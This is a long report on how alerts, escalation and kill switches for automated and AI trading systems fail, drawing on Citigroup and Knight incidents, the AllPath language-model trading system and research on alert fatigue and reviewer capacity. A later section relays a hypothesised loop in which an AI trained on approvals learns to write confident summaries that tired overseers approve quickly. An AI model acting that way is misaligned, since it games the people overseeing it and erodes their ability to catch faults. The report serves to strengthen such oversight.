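Citigroup's trader would have needed to look through 40 screens of 18 lines to see all 711 warnings. At one second per line, that takes about 12 minutes. All the warnings had the same cause, which would have been immediately clear from the total value of the basket. The software also raised the 284 alerts separately, even though the monitoring screen showed that they came from one desk and one trader. A single alert reading "284 orders worth $189 billion from one trader in six seconds" would have been hard to mistake for a client matter.

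The software should therefore group signals that share a source and a start time into one incident, add up their value, and put the total first. This preserves the total, most of which the second team's filter discarded. The firm still needs to keep the individual signals available, because two unrelated faults can start at the same time. The software should send the alert again if the exposure grows much larger, for example by doubling.

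An earlier loss at Citigroup shows why alerts should be linked and ranked. In May 2018 a client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, which would have left the firm with no position. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its size limit. The monitoring system listed the rejections without linking them or ranking them by size, and staff worked through the list in order. They fixed and resent part of the purchase but saw the rejected sale only after the closing auction had ended. The purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. In its own review, Citigroup concluded that the system should rank alerts by value and by how urgent they were for the auction.

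Suppose a faulty news feed leads a trading AI to buy shares in 30 banks at 10:02. Each order and each position is within its limit, but together the purchases come to €500,000 a minute. A useful alert at 10:03 might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Largest consequence | Bought €500,000 of bank shares in one minute and still buying |
| Reason for firing | Purchases are 8 times the usual rate for this time of day; the threshold is 4 times |
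| Current exposure | €500,000 long, with no hedge; updated one second ago |
| Possible cause | All 30 stocks started at 10:02; the last news item is 14 minutes old |
| Available actions | Pause purchases, cancel open orders, stop the system, or allow five more minutes |
| Who must act, and by when | Anna until 10:04:05, then Ben; purchases pause automatically at 10:05:20 |

The alert has to show current exposure, because an overseer who opens it two minutes late needs to know what the system holds now. If the software can't calculate a figure, the top of the alert should show that the figure is missing, and this should be a reason to hold the order. At Citigroup, the missing value of the basket produced only a soft warning, which the trader could override along with all the others.

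A clear total is not always enough. The second window at Citigroup did show $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" anyway. A comparison might have helped, since $196 billion was almost 2,000 times the soft limit for a basket. Retyping the total, the kind of deliberate action that ESMA recommends for soft blocks, would have been harder to do without thinking. (The next section covers the research on why people click through repeated warnings.)

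### Who receives it and who takes over

Knight's emails went to a group, which makes it easy for each member to assume someone else is dealing with the problem. An alert should go to one named person, who has to acknowledge it. If that person doesn't respond within a set time, the software should send it to a named deputy. In the example, Anna has about a minute before the alert goes to Ben.

Acknowledging the alert should stop it from moving on to the deputy, but only choosing an action should stop the countdown to the automatic pause. Otherwise, an overseer could click "acknowledge" to silence the alarm and then get distracted by a phone call. If Anna decides to let the system continue, she gives a reason and the alert returns five minutes later.

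The deputy needs the same authority and tools as the overseer, and enough familiarity with the system to recognize a fault. Citigroup's covering desk did not normally monitor suspended orders from the firm's own trading desks. The monitoring team was also short-staffed, with one position vacant for a year. Before each handover, a firm could send the deputy a test alert and require a response. If no qualified person is available, as on some public holidays, the system should trade with much lower limits or not at all.

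The escalation should use a channel that interrupts people, such as a phone call or a desk alarm. Email is suitable for recording the incident. The independent risk controller should receive large alerts at the same time as the trader, because a trader who has just made a mistake may be slower than others to recognize it.

The overseer should also be able to stop the system without asking for permission. In another Citigroup incident described by the PRA, in May 2021, a fault generated about 600 orders a second in one stock. A software bug had disabled the control that detects duplicate orders, so the firm's monitoring staff received no alert, and the exchange noticed the problem at 14:27. Citigroup's IT staff asked the execution desk for approval to cancel the order, and had cancelled it by 14:45. At 600 orders a second, the system generated about 650,000 of its roughly 1.07 million orders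 in those 18 minutes. The PRA doesn't say how much of that time was spent getting approval.

Outsiders may see a fault first, so they need a way to reach the overseer too. The European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to keep their monitoring staff reachable by regulators and trading venues at all times. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Knight's staff lacked this kind of information when positions appeared in an account with several possible sources.

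### When the system must stop first

Whether the overseer can respond in time depends on how fast the loss grows. The time available is

(largest acceptable loss − loss when the alert fires) ÷ loss per minute.

In the bank example, assume that reversing the purchases costs 3% of their value. (Citigroup lost about 3.4% of the value it sold.) Buying €500,000 a minute then costs €15,000 a minute. If the firm will accept a loss of €50,000 and the alert fires after one minute, the remaining €35,000 will be used up in 2 minutes and 20 seconds.

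Suppose the software takes 5 seconds to raise the alert, and Anna takes 30 seconds to notice it, 60 seconds to read it and check the news feed, and 25 seconds to pause the purchases. She finishes in two minutes, with 20 seconds to spare. But if she is away from her desk, the alert goes to Ben after a minute, and he would finish at three minutes. The loss by then would be €60,000, but the automatic pause at 2 minutes and 20 seconds limits it to €50,000.

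The table shows how the answer changes with the system's speed if the alert always fires once the system has bought €500,000 of shares.

| Purchases per minute | Loss per minute | Time left when the alert fires | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | €1,500 | 23 min 20 s | Alert the overseer, then the deputy |
| €500,000 | €15,000 | 2 min 20 s | Alert, with an automatic pause if nobody acts |
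| €10 million | €300,000 | 7 s | Pause first, then alert |

Knight and Citigroup both belong in the bottom row. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading, so a firm willing to lose $1 million would have had about six seconds to respond. At Citigroup, it would have had about 17 seconds. The Citigroup trader took three and a half minutes to cancel the basket after seeing that something was wrong.

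Average response times make alerts look safer than they are. If an overseer usually responds in two minutes but takes ten minutes in one incident out of ten, the firm should plan for ten minutes. The loss per minute may also rise during the incident, because each new order pushes the price further. The firm can measure response times with unannounced drills, including some at lunchtime and shortly after a handover.

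Pausing before a person has checked the alert costs money when the alert is false. In the bank example, pausing immediately instead of waiting two minutes for Anna saves €30,000 per real fault. If each needless pause costs €2,000 in missed trades, the immediate pause is worthwhile as long as there are fewer than 15 false alarms per real fault. For the system that buys €50,000 a minute, pausing two minutes earlier saves only €3,000, so even two false alarms per real fault would be too many. An automatic pause can therefore be worthwhile for a fast system even if the trigger is fairly unreliable.

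### Choosing a safe default

If nobody responds to an alert, the system follows its default. An order held by a soft block stays on hold, and the worst result is usually a missed trade. A system that is already trading continues to trade unless the firm has programmed a different outcome.

Cancelling all open orders can be riskier than letting some of them go through. Suppose a system is set to buy €5 million of shares in one bank and sell short €5 million in another, so that a fall in the whole sector costs the firm little. When the alert fires, the system has bought €4 million and sold short €1 million. If it stops there, the firm has €3 million of unhedged bank shares, and a 2% fall in the sector costs it €60,000. A better default is to block further purchases and let the system sell short another €3 million, which makes the two sides equal.

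This reduce-only mode depends on accurate records. If the venue's confirmations have stopped arriving, the system may already have sold €4 million without recording it. Selling another €3 million would then create a short position of €3 million. When the fault affects the position record or the price feed, the system should stop completely, and a person should check the position with the venue and hedge it through a separate system. The firm should decide in advance which mode each fault triggers, because the software has to switch modes before anyone has investigated.

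Automatically selling everything is a riskier default. Reversing Knight's $6.65 billion of positions at once would have required another burst of enormous orders. The decision to liquidate a large position seems better left to a person, or to an algorithm with strict limits on its share of market volume.

The European Commission's RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and to have alternative arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions. Because a kill switch leaves positions open, the firm also needs someone with the authority to hedge them, an account at a broker or venue that doesn't depend on the faulty system, and a recent test showing that both work.

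Restarting should take more effort than stopping. The person who approves a restart should know what caused the fault and have checked that the firm's position matches the venue's record. Knight's engineers made matters worse by changing the software before they understood the problem, while it was still connected to the market.

### How AllPath separates automatic actions from approvals

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a small trading system that uses several of these ideas. The system has run on language models from Anthropic since August 2026, and its one human operator is the paper's first author. One of its two accounts trades simulated money at live prices. The other mirrors the operator's real holdings but never sends an order.

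Each strategy has written rules, such as selling a stock if it falls below $170. Ordinary code, with no language model involved, checks the rules against market prices every 15 to 60 minutes. Each rule has a setting that determines what happens when its condition is met:

- *Notify* tells the operator.
- *Confirm* prepares an order and puts it in a queue for the operator's approval.
- *Auto* sends the order immediately, within fixed limits on value and number of trades, if the strategy also marks the rule as mechanical.

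The operator's response matters most for a confirm rule, because the order doesn't trade if the operator doesn't respond. That is a safe default for a purchase but not for a stop-loss, where a delay can lead to further losses. AllPath ran stop-losses on stocks as automatic rules, but it checked prices only every 15 to 60 minutes, which would be far too slow for a fast strategy.

The approval screen shows the price when the rule fired, the current price and the difference between them, and updates the last two whenever the operator opens it. In the demonstration, a rule to buy AMD shares below $155 fired at $154.62, but the price had risen to $164.15 by the time of the review, so the operator could see that it no longer met the rule's condition.

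After a rule fires, it can't fire again until the operator re-arms it by hand. This prevents a rule from buying the same stock at every check while the price stays low. It wouldn't have stopped Knight's fault, which was in the code that carried out orders after the decision to trade.

Turning a rule off after one use can also remove protection. Once, the broker's system returned a success message without an order number, and AllPath recorded orders that didn't exist, which left five rules off even though nothing had traded. The operator discovered this by reading the journal, and Zhang changed the code to treat a missing order number as an error. A firm could add an intermediate state, in which a rule can't fire again but doesn't count as completed until the venue confirms the order. The system would alert the overseer if no confirmation arrived within a few seconds.

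In another incident, four strategies stayed in draft mode for days, so their stop-losses were never active. Every screen still displayed them normally. AllPath now labels such strategies "not monitored" and shows when it last checked prices. A trading desk needs the same kind of signal, because an overseer can easily assume that no alerts means all is well.

AllPath also had a partial exit, in which it sold shares but could not close the related option positions for two and a half hours because a software component was missing. Its code never blocks an order to close an option because of the order's value, since "a gate that can trap the operator in a position is itself a hazard". However, a daily cap on the number of trades applies to these orders, so a system that has reached the cap could still be unable to close its positions.

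The results on human approval mostly concern delay. The operator approved 11 of 12 queued stock orders and rejected one. According to a note the AI wrote, the delay was roughly 20 to 120 minutes for volatile stocks, long enough for prices to cross back over the level that had triggered the order. One rule was meant to sell Micron shares above $1,050, but the order went through at $1,038.

AllPath's language model also reviews each day's trading and proposes changes to the rules. For the first two and a half weeks, every proposal waited for the operator, who approved four and rejected two. The median wait was 8.8 hours, and the longest, over a weekend, was 80.7 hours. Both rejected proposals would have led to buying more semiconductor shares after a price rise that the operator believed was temporary. Both had passed all the automatic checks, which test things such as order size and file format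 and can't judge whether a price rise will last.

For the next five weeks, the system applied these changes without approval, usually within two minutes. It applied 56, and the automatic checks rejected none. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the AI had added during this period, a median of eight days after their addition. A removal doesn't prove that the rule was bad, but the removed rules had been active until then. Proposals from the operator's own chats with the AI still needed approval. The operator approved 53, rejected one, and replaced three with newer versions before deciding on them.

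Approval rates this high could mean that the proposals were good or that the operator had stopped examining them closely, and we can't tell which from the counts. The chat proposals probably often reflected what the operator had asked for. With one operator, no real money at risk in the trading account and only 12 queued orders, the study is weak evidence of how well approval would work on a busy desk. It does give a realistic idea of how long orders wait when the person who must approve them has other things to do. A firm that wants answers within two minutes has to pay someone to sit at the screen or let the system act on its own.

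## Why people stop responding to alerts

An overseer can be at the screen and still fail to respond to alerts, as when a Citigroup trader clicked past 711 warnings. People usually call this alert fatigue, but a firm needs to know the cause, because a remedy for one cause can make another worse. For example, sending fewer alerts helps an overloaded overseer but may make one who already trusts the system too much even less watchful.

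### Five possible causes

Suppose Anna dismisses an alert about a price feed that really has frozen. She may have had 20 such alerts last week, all false. She may have had nine other alerts waiting, or seen familiar wording and clicked before reading it. She may have checked the feed but missed the fault because she hadn't seen a real one for a year. Or she may have assumed the AI would stop trading by itself if anything were wrong. The log would show the same dismissal in every case, but each cause would produce a different pattern over time.

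| Cause | When responses should get worse | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | After many false alarms, even on a quiet day | Fewer false alarms |
| Overload | When alerts arrive faster than the overseer can examine them | Fewer alerts at once, or more staff |
| Habituation | As the same message keeps appearing, even if it is accurate | Fewer repeats, or a change in how the message looks |
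| Rarity of real faults | When almost nothing the overseer examines is a fault | Practice on known faults |
| Over-reliance | After a long period in which the system was right | Checks that don't wait for an alert |

Direct measurements of how alert volume affects traders or trade-surveillance staff are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, hospitals and computer security teams, which resemble a trading desk to different degrees.

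### False alarms and distrust

Researchers distinguish between compliance, acting when an alert sounds, and reliance, trusting that all is well when none does. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed faults should reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this on 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. This happened in half of the 80 trials.

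One group worked without help. The others heard spoken alerts from a perfect system, one that caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, or one that raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The detection score in the table measures how well the students separated failures from normal readings, and a score of zero would mean they were guessing.

| Alert system | Response time when a real alert sounded | Detection score |
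|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s (to notice the same failures unaided) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

The students with many false alarms did worse than those with no alerts. They still responded to 93% of real alerts, but more slowly, probably because they checked the gauge first. They were also worse at the joystick task while the system was silent, even though it never missed a failure. False alarms therefore seem to damage trust in a system's silence as well as in its alerts. Each group had only about eight people, but these problems appeared even though 56% of the alerts were real, a far higher share than in most of the trading examples so far.

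A second experiment suggests that false alarms take up people's time without necessarily making them worse at finding real problems. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 volunteers at a university judged 50 simulated security alerts about logins from two distant cities. Half of the alerts were false for one group and 86% for the other. The volunteers didn't know these rates and never learned whether they had judged correctly.

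The group with more false alarms took 21.4 seconds per alert, compared with 15.6 seconds in the other group. Its median member escalated 86% of the real attacks, compared with 83%, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, only 33% of its escalations were correct, compared with 80%. The paper treats this as a loss of accuracy, but both groups judged about three-quarters of all alerts correctly. The group with more false alarms had a lower share of correct escalations because it saw 43 false alarms and only 7 real attacks. If the other group had judged that mix as well as it judged its own, only about 30% to 40% of its escalations would have been correct.

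An hour without feedback gives people little chance to learn to distrust an alarm. In other studies that the paper summarizes, people who were told what share of alarms were real responded to about that share, which is called probability matching. An overseer who did this with alerts of 5% precision would respond to one in 20 and, if nothing in the alert helped distinguish real alerts from false ones, would miss about 95% of the real ones. According to the same summary, people who can't check an alarm tend to respond to all alarms or to none, which is a good reason to include the evidence in the alert.

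Responses don't always fall in proportion to false alarms. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* found that drivers who had received a false alarm were slower to move over for an emergency vehicle, but two false alarms were no worse than one. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. The paper also cites simulator studies in which false alarm rates made little difference to compliance. Drivers have a second or two to react, so they are a poor model for an overseer who has two minutes. Still, a firm shouldn't assume that halving its false alarms will recover half of the lost responses.

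### Volume and repetition

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. Their software showed them about 1.3 million reminders, such as one that a patient was due for a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and less than 1% of the drug warnings.

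Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower with each additional reminder per visit, which would reduce a rate of 20% to 14%. It was 10% lower with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats (the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year). The numbers of patients and visits made no measurable difference, so the problem was the number of alerts attached to one decision more than the length of the working day. The trading equivalent would be five warnings about one parent order.

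These comparisons are between clinicians, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern. For example, clinicians with sicker patients get more reminders and may have better reasons to postpone them. The evidence on repeated reminders is also ambiguous. Clinicians dismissed 88% of repeats when they had dismissed the reminder the first time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it the first time. Some had probably stopped reading the reminders, but dismissing repeats is reasonable if, for instance, the patient has refused a vaccine.

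Ancker and colleagues also tracked six new reminders to look for habituation. Only one showed an early peak followed by a decline, and it was for flu vaccination, which many patients had probably received elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample. The clinicians were also already getting thousands of reminders a year, so they may have been used to them before the new ones appeared. But in an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

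Override rates, the share of alerts that people dismiss, are high throughout medicine, ranging from 49% to 96% in the research that Ancker and colleagues cite. The review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that the override rate for drug-allergy alerts at two large medical centers rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Habituation could explain this slow rise, but so could a decline in the alerts' accuracy.

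Studies also conflict on whether the volume of alerts affects how people respond to them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses with fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and collected data at only one point in time. In contrast, an influential systematic review that Ancker and colleagues discuss found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

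Testing what happens when alerts are removed should be more convincing, but the results are easy to misread. In one hospital, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. That drop could occur even if no pharmacist changed behavior. If the hospital had retired 50 of every 100 alerts, and pharmacists had been overriding all 50, they would still override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%. A firm that removes alerts should therefore compare responses to the alerts it kept, before and after the removal.

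Process control has the most definite guidance on alert volume. ISA-18.2, an alarm standard for chemical plants, refineries and similar sites, treats an average of about six alarms an hour per operator as acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. The alert budget example also used six an hour as the overseer's limit. However, plant operators often know the correct response to an alarm in advance, while a trading overseer may first have to work out whether anything is wrong, so six may be too many for complicated alerts.

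### Rare faults and systems that are usually right

Some overseers examine every alert and still miss the fault because they almost never see one. In an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock (2018), summarized in the paper on security alerts, people detected a smaller share of malicious emails when those emails were rarer. The paper suggests that its own volunteers showed no significant decline because 14% of their alerts were real, whereas Sawyer and Hancock saw the effect only when about 1% of emails were malicious. The detector that gave a trading overseer 112 alerts for each harmful decision is also near 1%.

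Practice may help people judge alerts. In another experiment from the same summary, one group trained on alerts of which 52% were real attacks, and another on alerts of which 12% were. Both groups then judged a new set in which 32% were real. The group that had seen more attacks in training caught more of the attacks in the new set and raised fewer false alarms. An overseer who has examined 30 injected faults will probably recognize the next one sooner than one who has only read about them.

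Over-reliance causes a different failure, in which the overseer stops looking because the system has worked well. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes apparent over-reliance as a recognized source of bad outcomes in many uses of computer support. Over-reliance isn't inevitable. Dixon and colleagues' students caught 95% of the failures that the miss-prone system did not flag, but they knew from the start that it would miss some. The overseer of a trading AI that has run for a year without a fault has had no such warning.

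*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper with no new experiment, argues that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. The agent produces plans and intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them, so people approve its requests without close attention. They also do less of the work themselves and lose the skill to judge it. As they lose track of what the system is doing, they become less prepared to take over in an emergency. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

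Mitchell and colleagues add that weak oversight could then shape the AI. If a developer trains the system using approvals as a sign of success, it may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve quickly. The researchers describe this as a possible feedback loop and give no case of it happening. A trading firm could create the same risk by using the overseer's order confirmations to train how its AI explains trades.

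One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorize while several steps are under way. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Much of their evidence concerns people who use AI for their own writing or programming. For example, experienced developers who supervised coding agents often assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Traders could plausibly lose skill for the same reason. A trader who has only watched an AI for two years may no longer know what a normal order in a small stock looks like. Regular trading by hand, perhaps in a simulator, might restore that knowledge, but fewer alerts would not.

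### Security analysts and trading staff

Analysts in security operations centers probably have the job most similar to a trading overseer's. They watch automated systems for rare problems, most of their alerts need no action, and a mistake can be expensive. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), 14 of 20 security staff agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Later interviews with 21 staff from seven centers showed that most of what analysts called false positives were correct detections of something the organization had chosen to allow, such as an outdated program that an old system still needed.

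A firm needs a better detector to reduce false readings, but it needs a record of what it permits to reduce accurate alerts about permitted behavior. The alerts on one half of a hedged pair, which the threshold panel removed, were accurate alerts of this kind. Analysts may come to distrust both kinds equally, since neither requires them to do anything.

Alahmadi and colleagues also describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target. Its new security software detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alert to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off. The researchers suggest that skepticism about alarms played a part, though it's impossible to tell from this case alone whether the problem was distrust or a poor handover.

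Interviews show how analysts experience their alerts but don't measure how many attacks the analysts miss as a result. Another interview study, by Kokulu and colleagues, found that security staff didn't consider false positives a significant problem. Ndichu and colleagues found few field tests among 87 core studies of AI tools for screening alerts. They also describe how analysts cope with long lists, for instance by suppressing whole categories or reading only the alerts that the software marks as severe, which saves time but hides the same faults every day.

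In finance, even basic figures are uncertain. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that more than 95% of surveillance and money-laundering alerts are false positives. It says that a human analyst reviews every alert, but doesn't measure how those analysts perform. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud in instant payments. Its designers had no public source for how long an analyst takes to review a case, so they assumed a median of six minutes. They also had to assume the analysts' accuracy.

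### A model of a tiring reviewer

If a person's attention runs out, sending them more decisions could make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this for AI agents that carry out programming tasks. Turan chose 125 actions, such as deleting files or installing software, to include many hard cases, and by hand labeled 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A guard program, based partly on a language model, gives each action a risk score and sends those at or above a threshold to a human reviewer.

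The reviewer's reliability is the chance of catching a dangerous action:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer is 100% reliable up to the 25th review. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review, to 80% at the 35th and 20% at the 65th, and remains at 20% after that.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard never escalates it or because a tired reviewer approves it. Escalating more actions reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. Turan tried different thresholds and found the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

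| Capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Danger that gets through at that rate | Danger that gets through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions get through at the best escalation rate, and about 47 (57%) get through when everything is escalated. The formula gives a roughly similar result for full escalation. Its reliability averages 48% over 125 reviews, so the reviewer would miss 52% of the dangerous actions if they were spread evenly. The reported 57% is slightly higher, presumably because more of them came late in the sequence.

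Turan states that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about real people. Nobody has fitted the curve to human reviewers. It also assumes that reviewers don't recover during breaks and that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. The failure rates are high partly because the guard was weak and two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, whereas harmful trades are very rare.

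The order of reviews also matters. In this model, escalating a harmless action does damage only because it uses up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer could examine the riskiest actions first, escalating harmless ones would do no damage. An overseer can't rank a whole day's trading alerts in advance, but the software can still sort the waiting alerts by risk.

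The same curve strongly supports an alert budget in the earlier trading example. Suppose an overseer with a capacity of 24 alerts receives all 504 daily alerts, of which 4.5 are real. Average reliability would be about 27%, so the overseer would catch 1.2 of the real ones. If a stricter threshold sent only 24 alerts and kept 2 of the real ones, the overseer would catch both. The shorter list leads to more real alerts being caught as long as it keeps more than 27% of them. That percentage would be higher if reliability fell more slowly as alerts increased, so a firm should measure its own overseers' reliability instead of using Turan's numbers.

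### Measuring fatigue from a firm's own records

Response time is the easiest measure to collect, but it can move in either direction. Overseers who have stopped reading alerts respond faster, while those who distrust an alert and check everything may respond more slowly, as both laboratory experiments found. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't increase when decisions become more complex. It is important to compare similar decisions. If the median time to confirm a soft block on order size falls from 40 seconds to 6, and the orders haven't changed, the trader has probably stopped checking them.

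The firm can also count how often overseers dismiss an alert without opening its details or scrolling through it. This measures attention more directly, but the first line of a well-written alert may contain everything the overseer needs. The rate is most informative for alerts whose first line isn't enough to make a decision.

Override rates are harder to interpret. An override here means dismissing an alert or confirming an order despite a soft block, not cancelling one of the AI's trades. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating an override as proof of fatigue, because the alert may be a duplicate or the person may have a good reason. The firm can check whether overrides were justified by asking a second person to judge the alerts without seeing the first decision. In this invented example, the overseer gets 100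 alerts a month.

| Month | Overridden | Harmless | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| June, if the alerts got worse | 90 | 88 | 2 |
| June, if the overseer got worse | 90 | 78 | 12 |

The override rate is 90% in both versions of June. In the first, the firm should repair the alert rule. In the second, the overseer let 12 real problems through and needs help.

Real faults are usually too rare for this comparison, so the firm can plant test cases among the ordinary alerts. If it plants 10 a month and the overseer normally catches 90% of them, six or fewer catches would happen by chance in only about 1% of months, so that result deserves attention. However, if the overseer's detection rate had fallen to 60%, the chance of seeing six or fewer catches in a given month would be only about 62%. The planted cases have to look like real faults, and the software must keep the overseer's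 response to them from cancelling real orders. They also take up part of the alert budget.

Planted cases can help separate the causes. If Anna never opens the planted alert, the likely problem is distrust, overload or habit. If she opens it and decides that nothing is wrong, she probably needs practice or better evidence in the alert. Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring how far accuracy falls during a shift. A drop from 90% in the first two hours to 70% in the last two suggests tiredness or overload, while 70% all day suggests distrust or lack of skill. Ten planted cases a month are too few for an hourly comparison, so the firm would have to combine results from several months or overseers.

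Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behavior to suit the measure. If a bonus depends on review time, an overseer can leave each alert open for a minute while doing something else. The records are more likely to stay reliable if the firm uses them to fix alerts and adjust shifts, and keeps them out of pay decisions.

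## Reducing alerts that fire too often

When an overseer gets too many alerts, the firm can usually remove most of them without raising a threshold if it first finds out why each rule fires so often. Raising every threshold until the number is manageable is the quickest solution, but it treats an alert about a broken connection the same way as an alert about a volatile morning.

### Finding out why there are so many

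Suppose an overseer can examine 24 alerts a day, the budget from the earlier example, but has received an average of 98 over the last 20 trading days. The firm sorts these 1,960 alerts by rule, instrument, time and outcome. (The figures are invented.)

| Rule | Alerts | Real | Where and when | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price move above a fixed size | 855 | 5 | All stocks, throughout | The market has become more volatile |
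| Order rate | 420 | 3 | All venues, since a software release | The new version quotes twice as many stocks |
| Position size (two rules) | 360 | 40 | Often in pairs, a second apart | The rules measure nearly the same thing |
| Position records that disagree | 200 | 170 | One venue | The system is losing trade confirmations |
| Age of price data | 125 | 2 | Small stocks, around midday | These stocks often go several minutes without a trade |

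A single rule produces 170 of the 220 real alerts, and they concern an ongoing connection fault. The firm needs to repair the connection and leave that rule's threshold alone, even though raising every threshold until three-quarters of the alerts disappeared would nearly meet the budget.

The firm could justify a higher threshold for the order rate, because it chose the old one for a version that quoted fewer stocks. It could also justify a higher threshold for price moves while the market stays volatile. A higher threshold would be the wrong remedy for the two position rules, because both would still fire about the same event.

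ESMA's minimum statistic, the number of times each control fires in a set period, would not have been enough for this diagnosis, because a total of 420 order-rate alerts doesn't show that they began with a software release. The firm should also divide the number of alerts by the number of orders or decisions. If a system trades twice as much and raises twice as many alerts, the system and the rule may both be working properly, although the overseer still has too much to read.

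The outcome column is the hardest to fill because a dismissed alert isn't necessarily a false one. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes a practice that helps. Staff record why they released an order that a soft block had stopped, and a supervisor separately reviews whether their reasons were good. The firm then uses the results to evaluate the control. If "approved hedge" is the reason for 80 of 100 releases and the supervisor agrees, the rule should probably take hedges into account.

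### Seven remedies and what they can hide

The table applies seven remedies to the example, starting with those that usually lose the least information.

| Remedy | Applied to | Alerts per day afterwards | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98 | – |
| Fix the cause | Position records | 89 | A fault whose symptom has gone |
| Merge duplicates | Position size | 81 | A second fault |
| Require the condition to persist | Order rate | 71 | Short, repeated bursts |
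| Use separate on and off levels | Position size | 66 | Growth while the alert is on |
| Adjust for market conditions | Price moves | 24 | Larger losses |
| Move to a daily report | Age of data in small stocks | 19 | A problem that can't wait a day |
| Raise the threshold | Order rate | 10 | Everything between the old and new levels |

Fixing the cause of an alert is the only remedy that also makes the trading safer, but a repair can stop the alert without fixing the fault. For example, an engineer could stop alerts about old prices by giving the last known price a new time stamp every second. The model would then trade on an old price that looked current. The firm should check the repair against an independent record, such as the trading venue's.

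Merging duplicates works well when two rules fire on the same event. But if the software merges all position alerts for a stock for the rest of the day, a harmless alert at 9:05 can hide a real one at 14:00. A merging period of a few minutes is safer.

A persistence rule triggers an alert only if the condition lasts, for example for three seconds in a row. If random noise pushed the order rate over its threshold in 5% of seconds, independently each time, the chance of it doing so in three given seconds would be about 1 in 8,000. Real bursts of orders cluster, so the improvement will be smaller. The rule also misses a fault that repeatedly sends 100 orders a second for two seconds and then pauses for 58. That fault sends 12,000 orders an hour without an alert, so the firm also needs to count orders over a longer period. The wait must also fit within the five seconds that RTS 6 allows for an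 alert to appear.

Giving an alert separate on and off levels prevents repeated firing when a measurement hovers around its threshold. If a position moves from 59% of its limit to 61%, 59%, 62%, 58% and 61%, an alert at 60% fires three times. If the alert turns on at 60% and off only below 55%, it fires once. But the position could then grow to 95% without firing a new alert, so the firm should add another at, say, 80%.

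Alerts that are worth knowing about but don't need an immediate response can go in a daily report. In the example, the firm does this with about five alerts a day about slow price updates in small stocks, while slow updates for heavily traded stocks still raise an immediate alert. Somebody has to be responsible for reading the report. The daily number of slow updates can also have its own alert threshold, because 15 in a day instead of five probably have a single cause, such as a failing data feed.

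Raising a threshold comes last because it hides every event between the old and new levels, whatever the cause. Suppose a firm doubles its limit of 50 messages a second across all stocks because its system now quotes twice as many stocks. A fault that sends 60 messages a second in one stock would no longer trigger the alert on its own. A separate limit for each stock would still catch it.

Exempting a whole category of orders is more drastic, because it leaves those orders with no upper limit. FINRA lists this among the failings it has found at brokers. Some excluded certain aggressively priced order types from their price controls, even though such controls are especially useful for those orders.

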